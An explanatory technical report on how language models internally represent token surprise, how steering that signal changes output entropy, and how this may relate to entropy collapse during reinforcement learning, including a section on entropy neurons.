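# Internal surprise signals in language models and their role in entropy collapse

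## Surprise, entropy and how language models are trained

A language model produces text one piece at a time, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces. Surprise measures how improbable a piece of text was under the model's prediction, and entropy measures how widely the prediction spreads over the possible continuations. Both measures come from information theory, and anyone who can see the model's probabilities can calculate them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, reported that language models also represent surprise internally, and that artificially changing this internal signal changes the entropy of the next prediction. Entropy also changes during training. When developers improve a model by reinforcement learning, its entropy tends to fall, sometimes almost to zero, which they call entropy collapse. Whether these two findings are related is largely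 untested.

### The next-token distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a simplified model with four words to choose from gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

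Suppose the model has predicted a distribution P for the next position and a particular token x then appears there. The surprise of that token is

S = −ln P(x)

With the natural logarithm, surprise is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 has zero surprise, and surprise grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The term is purely mathematical and implies nothing about feelings. Many papers use the term "surprisal" instead, including *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies entropy during training.

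Output entropy belongs to the whole distribution and does not depend on which token turns up:

H = −Σ P(v) ln P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Excess surprise is the difference S − H. It is positive when a token is more surprising than expected given the model's uncertainty, and negative when it is less surprising.

A made-up distribution over three tokens shows how these fit together:

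| Token | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Excess surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.36 | −0.45 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.30 | 1.50 |

The entropy is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.80 nats. (The last column uses unrounded values.) Three equally likely tokens would give ln 3, about 1.10 nats, and putting all the probability on one token would give zero. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, here about 2.2.

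If a program draws many tokens from this distribution, about 70% will be A, 20% B and 10% C, so their average surprise will also be about 0.80 nats. For any distribution, the average surprise of tokens sampled from it equals its entropy, so the average excess surprise is zero. Individual draws still deviate. Most are A, which is a little less surprising than average, and the occasional B or C is surprising enough to offset them.

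### Temperature, and whose text it is

The equality depends on sampling from the distribution exactly as the model gives it. Developers often change the distribution first by dividing every logit by a number τ, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the top word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while a temperature of 10 makes all four words nearly equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

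At a temperature of 0.5, the three-token distribution becomes roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Each token's surprise, measured against the model's original probabilities, doesn't change, but A is sampled more often, so the average surprise drops from 0.80 to 0.49 nats. Greedy decoding lowers it to 0.36, the surprise of A alone, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.09. Text generated at low temperature therefore has a lower average surprise than the entropy of the model's original distribution.

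On-policy text is text the model itself generated ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model as it chooses actions, here tokens). Off-policy text comes from any other source, such as a web page, a user or another model, and its average surprise need not equal the model's entropy. If a writer used A, B and C with frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the reverse of the example model's probabilities, the average surprise would be 1.97 nats while the model's entropy stayed at 0.80. Off-policy text can also be less surprising than the entropy implies, for example if the writer always chose A, as greedy decoding would.

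Reinforcement learning papers often use "off-policy" more narrowly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a training program that generates a batch of answers, splits it into smaller batches and updates the model after each. From the second update on, the answers come from a slightly older version of the model, and the paper already counts them as off-policy. Below, "off-policy" has the wider meaning unless otherwise stated.

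### The stages of training

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Training minimises the model's average surprise, which is the negative log probability it gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. At this stage the model is always given the true preceding text, never its own guesses, so everything it reads is off-policy. The result is a base model.

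Pretraining also penalises false confidence. If A, B and C follow some phrase 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, a model minimises its average surprise, at 0.80 nats, by matching those frequencies. A model that gave A a probability of 0.98 and B and C 0.01 each would average about 1.40 nats. A well-trained base model therefore has to keep its predictions spread out where text can continue in several ways.

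Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same loss on instructions paired with good responses, but computes the loss only on the response tokens. People or other models usually wrote those responses, so this stage is off-policy too.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, on a talk by Archit Sharma, contrasts this direct use of the pairs with older methods that first train a separate model to score responses and then repeatedly sample new ones from the model being trained.

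Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. The model writes its own attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Only this stage of the four depends on the model's own current output. It also lacks pretraining's penalty on overconfidence, because a checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one does not lower the score when a model always solves a problem the same way.

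The order can vary, and some developers skip stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented family of models, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Reinforcement learning gave larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT. The family is useful here because researchers can compare checkpoints of the same model from before and after each stage.

### Rollouts, advantages and GRPO

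During reinforcement learning, the model samples answers called rollouts, and each one is scored. A rollout's advantage is its score minus a baseline, which is how well the model usually scores on that prompt. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive advantage changes the model's weights so that the rollout's tokens become more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable.

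Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets its baseline by generating several answers to the same prompt and averaging their scores. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original method also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) omits this step. GRPO also limits how much each token can contribute to an update once its probability has moved too far. This limit, known as clipping, has side effects on entropy.

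This scheme gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive step or is just a comma. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This happens more often once a model's answers have become nearly identical, which is one practical reason developers worry about losing variety.

### Hidden states and steering

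A language model turns incoming tokens into outgoing probabilities through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-70B, the model used in most of Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiments, has 80. At each token position, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it to the next layer. The logits come from the last layer. A hidden state can draw on the current token and all earlier ones, so the network has the information to compute, at some layer, how well the current token matched its prediction.

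Researchers look for such information by collecting many hidden states and checking whether they vary systematically with a known quantity, such as surprise. A systematic pattern shows that the information is present, but not that the rest of the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Steering doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends when researchers stop adding the vector.

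### Three things called collapse

The literature uses "collapse" for at least three different changes, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

The first, and the only one this report calls entropy collapse, is a fall in policy entropy over the course of training. Policy entropy is output entropy averaged over the tokens a model generates during reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues average over all tokens in a batch, while Park and colleagues average within each answer first, so that long answers do not count for more. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes the collapse as a rapid decay to values near zero. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Jin and colleagues tried to hold entropy at its level from before training, with a threshold of 0.37 nats. A standard GRPO run without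 that protection had an entropy of only 0.018 nats, a drop from about 1.4 effective options per token to 1.02.

A low average entropy can have quite different causes. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy may fall because the model has stopped making certain errors, dropped redundant phrasings, or lost valid ways of solving a problem. It calls collapse harmful only when the range of distinct correct solutions shrinks and the model also does worse when it gets many attempts at a problem or faces unfamiliar ones.

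In the second phenomenon, context-dependent entropy reduction, the same model with unchanged weights has lower output entropy in some contexts than in others. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on text from other sources. The distinction is easy to miss in training logs because policy entropy is measured only on text the model has just generated. If training made a model more confident about its own answers but didn't change its predictions on other text, the drop in policy entropy would look like a general loss of uncertainty.

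The third is a narrowing of topics. Topic entropy is the spread of subjects a model might choose when given an open request, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this "semantic entropy", a name other researchers use for the spread of meanings among a model's answers to a question. Topic entropy can be low while token-level entropy is high, as when a model always picks haggis but describes it in a hundred different ways. The reverse can happen when a model picks freely among fifty dishes but is nearly certain of every word once it has settled on one.

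### The question

An internal signal that acts while a model reads might help explain what happens to the model over training. As training makes the model more confident, its own tokens would carry less surprise, so the internal signal would drop, which would lower entropy further. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest such a cascade as one possible explanation of their findings, but they did not test it.

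Excess surprise also appears in the mathematics of training. Luo and colleagues prove that raising a token's logit increases entropy if the token's surprise is above the entropy, and decreases it if the surprise is below. In the three-token example, raising C's logit spreads the distribution out, while raising A's sharpens it. This is weak evidence for a link between a model's internal surprise signal and changes in its entropy, because the result follows from the softmax function and would hold for a network with no internal representation of surprise.

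Rollouts sampled at temperature 1, as in Park and colleagues' training runs, have an average excess surprise of zero, however far entropy has fallen. If the internal signal affects the next prediction only when a token is more or less surprising than expected, it would not consistently raise or lower entropy as the model reads its own rollouts, and so would not cause the cascade. The cascade could still happen if the absolute level of surprise matters, or if something else lowers entropy even when surprise is exactly as expected.

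## An internal signal of surprise and its effect on output entropy

Asvin G. and Lindsey investigated whether a network itself computes how surprising a token was, and whether the result affects its next prediction. They worked mostly with Llama-3.1-70B, comparing the base model with the instruct model, which Meta trained further to hold conversations as an assistant. They looked for patterns in the network's hidden states that represent surprise. To test whether surprise affects the next prediction, they first changed the incoming token and then changed the hidden states directly.

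### Reading surprise from hidden states

At layer 21, where most of the published measurements come from, the network can only estimate how surprising a token was, and the estimate may differ from the exact value −ln P(x). The last layer at the previous position produces the prediction for each token. Information passes between positions only through attention, which lets a layer draw on what lower layers computed earlier in the text. Layer 21 therefore has access only to a partly formed prediction from the previous position, not the finished probabilities.

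To look for such a signal, Asvin G. and Lindsey recorded hidden states while the model processed text. They sorted the hidden states by how surprising the incoming token was, divided them into bins of equal size, and averaged each bin to get a "surprise centroid". With 20 bins, the first centroid is the average hidden state for the 5% least surprising tokens, and the last is the average for the 5% most surprising. Averaging keeps what the hidden states in a bin have in common and cancels out differences between them, such as the subject of the text.

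They repeated the procedure for other quantities, for a total of eight features. Three concern the current token: its surprise, its excess surprise, and the entropy of the distribution that predicted it. Others are the surprise of the previous token and the entropies of the model's next two predictions. They also used running averages, which look either backward or forward in the text and weight nearby tokens most heavily.

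For every feature, the centroids lay along a curve in bin order. The curve's shape was much the same with 40 bins as with 20, so it probably does not depend on the number of bins. In the base model, the curves kept a similar shape from roughly layer 10 to layer 60. When the instruct model processed its own replies, the shape changed fairly sharply around layer 20.

The ordered curves show that hidden states vary systematically with surprise, but they do not prove that the network represents surprise itself. Surprising tokens are often rare words, names or the first words of a new sentence, and any of these could shift the average hidden state.

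A simpler experiment on a much smaller model gives similar evidence. *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, an undated post, describes fitting a linear map from Llama-3.2-1B's hidden states to the logit the model had given the current token one position earlier. In the second half of the network, except for the last layer, the map accounted for more than 60% of the variation in that logit. The post probably predates Asvin G. and Lindsey's work, since it responds to *Fresh in memory* (2025) as a recent paper.

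A logit doesn't quite measure surprise, because a token's probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. Common words may tend to have high logits wherever they appear, in which case a linear map could predict the logit fairly well just by identifying the token.

Neither experiment shows that the rest of the network uses the information. Researchers can extract much from hidden states, including information with no obvious role in predicting text. *Fresh in memory*, for example, reports that after a model was fine-tuned in six stages, its hidden states revealed the order of the stages. The post's author had wondered whether the surprise result might explain this, because recently learned material might be less surprising to a model.

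Some reinforcement learning research studies a different kind of surprise, called reward prediction error, which is a change in how well things are expected to turn out. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes neurons whose activity follows this error as a model works through a problem. In one mathematics example, a neuron's activity spiked around the 200th token, when the model derived a key conclusion, and dropped between the 300th and 400th, when it made a mistake. Reward prediction error need not coincide with token surprise, because a wrong digit can be a highly probable token and still ruin an answer.

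### Do the curves depend on whose text it is?

Asvin G. and Lindsey computed the centroids in three settings: the base model on web text, the instruct model on the same kind of web text, and the instruct model on its own replies in chat format. For the instruct model, the web text is off-policy and the replies are on-policy.

They compared the resulting curves using cosine similarity and centered kernel alignment (CKA). At each value of a feature, cosine similarity compares the directions of the vectors from the average hidden state to the centroid in the two settings. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. CKA compares the curves' shapes, regardless of direction, by checking whether centroids that are similar in one setting are also similar in the other. Two curves with the same shape but lying at right angles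 to each other would have a cosine similarity near zero and a CKA of 1.

The main text and Appendix C.3 give different figures:

| Comparison | Cosine similarity | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Base model on web text and instruct model on its own replies (main text) | Near zero across all 80 layers | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| The same comparison at layer 21 (appendix) | −0.06 to −0.38 | At least 0.79 for six features, 0.16 and 0.23 for the other two |
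| Base and instruct models, both on web text, at layer 21 (appendix) | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven features, 0.07 for the other | Low (0.19) only for the feature with the low cosine |

On web text, the instruct model represents most of these quantities in roughly the same directions as the base model. Both the main text and the appendix report that the directions differ on the instruct model's own replies. However, the main text describes the shapes of the curves as only partly preserved, while the appendix reports them as nearly unchanged for six of the eight features. The appendix figures come from a single layer, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the paper does not reconcile the two sets of results.

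The comparison between the base model on web text and the instruct model on its own replies changes the model, the format and the source of the text at once. As a control, Asvin G. and Lindsey gave the instruct model conversations in the same chat format and varied only whether the assistant's replies came from the model itself or from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model from Alibaba. The two sets of centroids were still nearly at right angles. They conclude that the difference depends mainly on whether the text is the model's own.

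Subtracting averages before computing cosine similarity could also contribute to the apparent rotation. Suppose that surprise averages 3 nats on web text and 0.3 nats on the model's own replies. A surprise of 1 nat is then below average for web text and above average for the replies. If the calculation subtracts each setting's average, the two vectors for 1-nat tokens will point in opposite directions even if the model encodes surprise along the same line in both settings. The web-text comparison between the two models largely avoids this problem, because surprise has a similar range in both. The Qwen control may not, since a model assigns lower surprise to its own replies than to another model's. Comparing the direction from low to high surprise within each curve would show how much of the rotation is real.

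### Replacing one token

To test whether surprise affects the next prediction, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the preceding text fixed and varied a single token. The model processed a context and produced a distribution with entropy H. The researchers then appended one token with surprise S, ran the model again, and recorded the entropy H′ of the new distribution. They did this from the same context for tokens at twenty ranks in the original distribution, from the most probable downward. In one context, "were" was the most probable word, "lived" also ranked high, and "built" was less likely but still plausible.

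The test had three conditions. In the first, the instruct model received 20 chat prompts, such as a question about how vaccines work, and the appended token became the first token of its reply. In the second, the same model processed 50 passages of web text without chat formatting. In the third, the base model processed 50 passages of web text.

In each condition they fitted a straight line relating the proportional change in entropy to the proportional excess surprise:

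(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Multiplying through by H gives

H′ ≈ H + a(S − H) + βH

The sensitivity, a, is how many nats entropy rises for each nat of excess surprise. The intercept, β, is the proportional change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. If β is −0.4, such a token lowers entropy by 40%.

The sensitivity was similar in all three conditions. The intercept was near zero for both models on web text, but strongly negative in the chat condition. So on web text, entropy rose after tokens that were more surprising than expected, fell after tokens that were less surprising, and otherwise stayed about the same. In chat, entropy fell even when the token was exactly as surprising as expected.

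The paper plots these fits but doesn't state a and β in the text, so this example uses illustrative numbers. It uses a sensitivity of 0.1 and the distribution from the previous section, in which A, B and C have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.80 nats.

| Appended token | Excess surprise (nats) | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.45 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
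| B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| C | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Average, weighted by probability | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

With β at zero, token A lowers entropy slightly, tokens B and C raise it, and the average stays at 0.80. With β at −0.4, all three tokens lower entropy. Only a token with a surprise of about 4 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%, would leave entropy unchanged.

The equation uses excess surprise, S − H, but the test cannot show that the network subtracts H from S. Within a single context H is fixed, so S and S − H differ only by a constant. The equation is equivalent to H′ ≈ aS + (1 + β − a)H, which does not contain excess surprise. In either form, the average new entropy is (1 + β)H for tokens sampled from the model at temperature 1, so whether entropy tends to drift as a model processes its own text depends on β.

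The fit also has a statistical weakness. Both sides of the equation divide by H, so a low H can raise both ratios together even if surprise has no effect. For example, if S and H′ were always 1 nat, both ratios would be 4 in a context where H is 0.2 and −0.5 in a context where H is 2. These points would fall exactly on a line with a slope of 1. Contexts where the model is nearly certain also produce extremely large ratios, which can dominate a fit. Comparing tokens within one context avoids both problems. The experiment's design allows that comparison, but the published equation pools many contexts.

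Token position might also explain the negative intercept. All the chat measurements come from the very start of a reply, while the web passages were already under way. A model may have several ways to open an answer about vaccines, and once it has written "Vaccines" or "There", much of that uncertainty is gone. Entropy would then fall after the first token even if chat formatting had little effect. Measuring β in the middle of replies would help separate the two explanations. A large proportional drop can't continue at every token anyway, because entropy would soon be close to zero.

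### Temperature

A second test varies the sampling temperature instead of making substitutions. The average excess surprise is negative at temperatures below 1 and positive at temperatures above 1. In the three-token example, it is −0.32 nats at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.29 nats at 2. If surprise affects entropy as the web-text fits suggest, entropy should fall over the course of a text generated at low temperature and rise at high temperature.

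Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base model continue web text 20 times at each temperature and measured its entropy at every position. Entropy stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one. The base model has had no chat training or reinforcement learning, so whatever causes this drift must already be present after pretraining.

The flat curve at a temperature of 1 differs from some earlier observations. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, cite past work in which entropy per token rose and quality declined as generated texts grew longer. They treat this as error accumulation. Twenty continuations may be too few to reveal a slow rise, or the rise may appear only in longer texts.

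The decline at low temperature also has a familiar explanation. Low-temperature text tends to become repetitive, and a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict whether or not the network tracks surprise.

### Could ordinary prediction explain the results?

Changing a token to alter its surprise also changes what the text is about and what can sensibly follow. A good predictor would respond to those changes, so its output entropy could rise after surprising tokens even if it had no internal measure of surprise.

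As a toy example, suppose a text comes from one of two sources, and each token is either X or Y. The first source is monotonous and produces X 99% of the time, while the second produces X and Y equally often. A predictor initially assigns 95% probability to the monotonous source. It therefore gives Y a probability of about 3.5% as the next token, and the entropy of its prediction is 0.15 nats.

If X appears, the surprise is only 0.04 nats, and the predictor becomes slightly more confident in the monotonous source, so its entropy drops to 0.11. If Y appears, the surprise is 3.37 nats, and the probability of the varied source jumps from 5% to 72%. The predictor now expects a much more even mixture of X and Y, so its entropy rises to 0.66. The calculation uses only Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, and never feeds a measure of surprise into the next prediction.

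In the same example, entropy falls on average. The probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is 0.13 nats, about 15% below the starting value, because each token provides some evidence about the source. The start of a model's reply may be similar, since much about what kind of reply it will be is still uncertain. Ordinary updating could therefore produce a negative β as well as a positive a.

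There is evidence that transformers, the type of network behind these models, track information of this kind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers trained to predict sequences from known generating processes. They found that hidden states linearly encode belief states, which are the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the possible current states of the process. These belief states contained information about the entire future of the sequence, beyond the next token.

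*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion paper, reports a further experiment whose results are consistent with updating in a large language model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played a noir detective, a pirate captain or a drill sergeant and answered a question about looking at the stars. The model then processed each answer again, with either the original role instruction or an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times higher under the assistant instruction. The gap had narrowed considerably by token 80, as one would expect if the model gradually identified the character from the text. The experiment did not measure the effect of surprise on entropy.

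Its surprise values for the first token of each answer look doubtful. They range from 15 to 22 nats, even under the instruction that produced the answer. A token with a surprise of 15 nats has a probability of about one in three million, so the model should almost never have sampled it. G. attributes the values to high entropy at the start of a reply, but Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed 11.8 nats. An artefact in scoring the first position seems more likely. The later tokens are more informative, though the published averages are cumulative and include the first token.

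### Steering along the surprise centroids

Replacing a token with a more surprising one also changes the meaning of the text. Steering avoids this problem by altering only the hidden states and leaving the text unchanged. If the model then behaves as though it had received a more surprising token, that is better evidence that the internal signal affects its behavior.

Asvin G. and Lindsey took the vector from the average hidden state to a given surprise centroid, multiplied it by one half, and used it to shift the hidden states in layers 0 to 39, the first half of the network. In symbols, if c is the centroid for a bin and m is the average, they added

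0.5 × (c − m)

They repeated this for each bin and measured output entropy. They divided the contexts into groups of ten based on their pre-steering entropy.

Steering towards low-surprise centroids lowered output entropy, and steering towards high-surprise centroids raised it. This held whether the centroids came from the instruct model's own replies or from the base model. The effect was large, with entropy changing by roughly as many nats as separated the bins.

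The decrease in entropy is more informative than the increase. Disturbing a network in almost any way might make its predictions less certain, so the increase could simply reflect damage. Damage less easily explains why steering towards low surprise makes the predictions more certain while steering towards high surprise makes them less certain. However, a vector unrelated to surprise might also have opposite effects when its sign changes. Asvin G. and Lindsey do not report steering with random vectors of the same length, which would show how unusual the surprise direction is.

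The result also does not establish that surprise itself causes the effect on entropy. The centroids preserve anything that surprising tokens tend to have in common. If high-surprise tokens mostly occur in passages that are hard to predict, their average hidden state may also carry information about the passage. Pushing the model towards that average could raise entropy by making the context look like unpredictable text. To isolate surprise, researchers could build centroids from tokens matched for frequency, position and the entropy of the preceding prediction. Excess surprise would suit this test because it partly separates an unexpected token from a context where everything is hard to predict. The published steering results use raw surprise, so they do not show whether the network responds to surprise or excess surprise.

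The intervention may also exaggerate the signal's normal role because of its size. The researchers shifted the hidden states by half the distance to a centroid at each of 40 successive layers. Each layer adds its own contribution to the hidden state it receives and passes the result on, so shifts in similar directions accumulate. The total could be much larger than the differences that occur in normal text. The effect shows what the network can do under this intervention, but the signal may contribute less without it.

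### Steering along the entropy centroids

One of the eight features was the entropy of the prediction the model is about to make. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that steering along the centroids for this feature had almost no effect, though one might expect it to be the most direct way to control output entropy.

They used 20 entropy centroids from the instruct model's own replies, ranging from 0 to 0.93 nats, and tested them on eight chat contexts and eight passages of web text. Steering from the lowest centroid to the highest changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 nats on web text. If the direction fully controlled entropy, the change should have been about 0.93 nats. The fitted slopes were 0.011 for chat and 0.035 for web text, where full control would give 1.

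The hidden states trace a curve as upcoming entropy varies, but moving them along that curve hardly changes the output entropy. This illustrates that a network does not necessarily use the information that can be read from it. The curve may reflect other processes that determine entropy, much as a fuel gauge's needle reflects the amount of fuel but moving it does not change that amount. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that output entropy depends substantially on the internal representation of surprise, but not on the representation of entropy that they identified.

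The contrast between the two steering tests is less clean than it first appears, because they differed in several ways:

| | Surprise centroids | Entropy centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 0–39 | 4–20 |
| Multiple of the distance from the average | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contexts | Ten in each baseline-entropy group | Eight chat, eight web |
| Source of centroids | Instruct model's own replies, and base model | Instruct model's own replies |
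| Change in entropy | Roughly the distance between bins | 0.04 and 0.06 nats over a 0.93-nat range |

The null result for entropy is probably not due to a lack of overall strength. Multiplying the number of layers by the strength at each gives 25.5 for entropy and 20 for surprise. But this crude measure does not account for the lengths of the vectors. Most predictions in the model's own replies have very low entropy, so the centroids may lie close together, and even one and a half times the distance between them would then be a small intervention.

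The choice of layers is a more serious difference. The entropy test stopped at layer 20, so if surprise steering has most of its effect in layers 21 to 39, the two tests are hardly comparable. Later layers could also undo an early change to the entropy representation by recalculating it from the text. A direct comparison would steer along both sets of centroids at the same layers, in the same contexts and with vectors of equal length. So far, the experiments provide stronger evidence for a causal effect of the surprise centroids than for a special role for surprise over entropy.

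Other researchers have found directions related to uncertainty that do have causal effects. In *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction*, several openly available models had to choose between two options with no correct answer, under instructions to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Comparing hidden states under the two kinds of instruction yielded a linear direction, and steering along it changed output entropy even without any such instruction. The null result therefore applies to finding a direction by sorting hidden states by upcoming entropy, and directions found in other ways may still control entropy.

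*U-Space* (2026) reports a similar result for several categories of uncertainty. Its method scores each token in a model's reasoning for each category, so researchers can follow how the uncertainty develops. Steering hidden states along the category directions during prompt processing induced uncertainty. This differs from raising the entropy of a single prediction, because a model can express doubt in its reasoning while being nearly certain of each word.

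Even in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an entropy-related direction can strongly influence behaviour. In G.'s companion paper, the model judged whether it had written a short summary. Before steering, the average probability it gave to being the author was 0.85 for its own summaries and 0.16 for summaries by people. The steering direction came from hidden states sorted by entropy one position further ahead than in the null experiment. Pushing hidden states strongly towards low entropy at every position in layers 0 to 28 raised the probability to about 0.99 for both kinds of summary, while pushing them equally far towards high entropy lowered it to about 0.05.

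The effect depended on where in the text G. applied the vector. When G. steered only the tokens before the summary towards low entropy, Llama's probability of claiming human summaries as its own rose from 0.16 to 0.71. Steering only the summary never led the model to claim a human text, and at full strength in either direction it made the model deny writing its own summaries. A component related to the running average of entropy over the preceding text accounted for about 90% of the steering effect. This suggests that Llama uses a cumulative estimate of how predictable a text has been, at least when judging authorship.

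Such a cumulative signal would also matter for output entropy, because the substitution test changes only one token at a time. If the network also responds to a running average, the effect of one surprising token would depend on the tokens before it, and a long run of predictable tokens could have a larger effect than the one-token equation implies. The authorship experiment does not test this, because it measured the model's answer about who wrote the summary, not the entropy of its predictions. It also used only 20 summaries of each kind.

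### From the signal to the next prediction

Asvin G. and Lindsey say they do not know how representations of surprise change output entropy. Some part of the network has to turn a shift in the early or middle layers into logits that are further apart or closer together. Entropy neurons may carry out the final step. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes them as scaling the logits down through the last normalisation layer. No experiment has yet traced a path from the surprise centroids to these neurons or to any other component.

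It is also unclear how general the effect is. The centroid, substitution and steering experiments all used Llama-3.1-70B, in its base or instruct version. Llama-3.2-1B belongs to the same family, and the work on it supports only the claim that hidden states contain information about past predictions. G.'s experiments used the same 70B instruct model and came from the same research project. Apparently no one has independently replicated the causal results. Asvin G. and Lindsey note that their prompts were simple and that they did not test settings where a model's own text alternates with documents or output from software tools. Surprise would probably vary much more between passages in such settings.

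The most important missing experiment would combine substitution with steering. Steering shows that changing the signal is enough to change entropy, but not that a surprising token normally changes entropy through the signal. To test that, researchers could append a surprising token, then reset only the surprise component of the hidden states to the value it would have had after an expected token. If entropy no longer rose, the signal would explain the usual rise. If entropy rose as before, the token must raise it mainly in another way, such as through ordinary updating about what kind of text is likely to follow.

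Asvin G. and Lindsey ran an experiment of this type on a different behaviour, the model's reports of whether someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. They could reverse the model's verdict by replacing stored information about the user's prompt. They then split the effect of that replacement into the part within the space spanned by their entropy and surprise centroids and the part outside it. The part outside reproduced the full effect, while the part inside left the verdict unchanged, so the surprise signal did not cause the reversal in this behaviour.

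## Other internal mechanisms that set a model's confidence

Asvin G. and Lindsey steered the first half of Llama-3.1-70B's layers, but the logits come from the last layer. Other researchers have found features closer to the output that affect its entropy, including two types of neuron in the last layer and the shape of the path that hidden states follow from token to token. Any of these could carry the effect of surprise to the output, or change entropy for reasons unrelated to surprise.

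### Entropy neurons

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a feed-forward part made up of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by that number and adds the result to the hidden state. Neurons in the last layer usually affect the prediction by making particular tokens more or less likely.

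In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed that some neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large output vectors but little direct effect on the logits. Gurnee and colleagues independently found the same neurons, observed that activating them changed entropy more than activating other neurons did, and named them entropy neurons. They were puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a large output vector should shrink unless it is useful. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues explained how these neurons work.

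Entropy neurons act through the last two steps before the softmax. First, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the hidden state's components and divides by their standard deviation, which gives all hidden states about the same length. (Llama models use a variant that skips the subtraction.) The unembedding matrix then converts the result into logits. In GPT-2 Small, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the hidden state longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number, and all the logits shrink.

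Suppose the part of the hidden state that affects the logits has length 3, and the rest has length zero. An entropy neuron then adds a vector of length 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the logits. The two parts are at right angles, so the total length is now 5. Once LayerNorm has restored the original length, the useful part is only three fifths as long as before, and every logit is multiplied by 0.6. For the tokens A, B and C from the earlier examples, this gives:

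| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.95 | 0.70 | 1.17 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.17 |

Entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.98 nats, but the tokens' ranking by probability does not change. This is equivalent to raising the temperature from 1 to 1.67, except that the amount of rescaling can differ at every token because it depends on the neuron's activation.

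To check that LayerNorm is responsible, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in GPT-2 Small to their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, then repeated this with LayerNorm's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. LayerNorm's rescaling accounted for around 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

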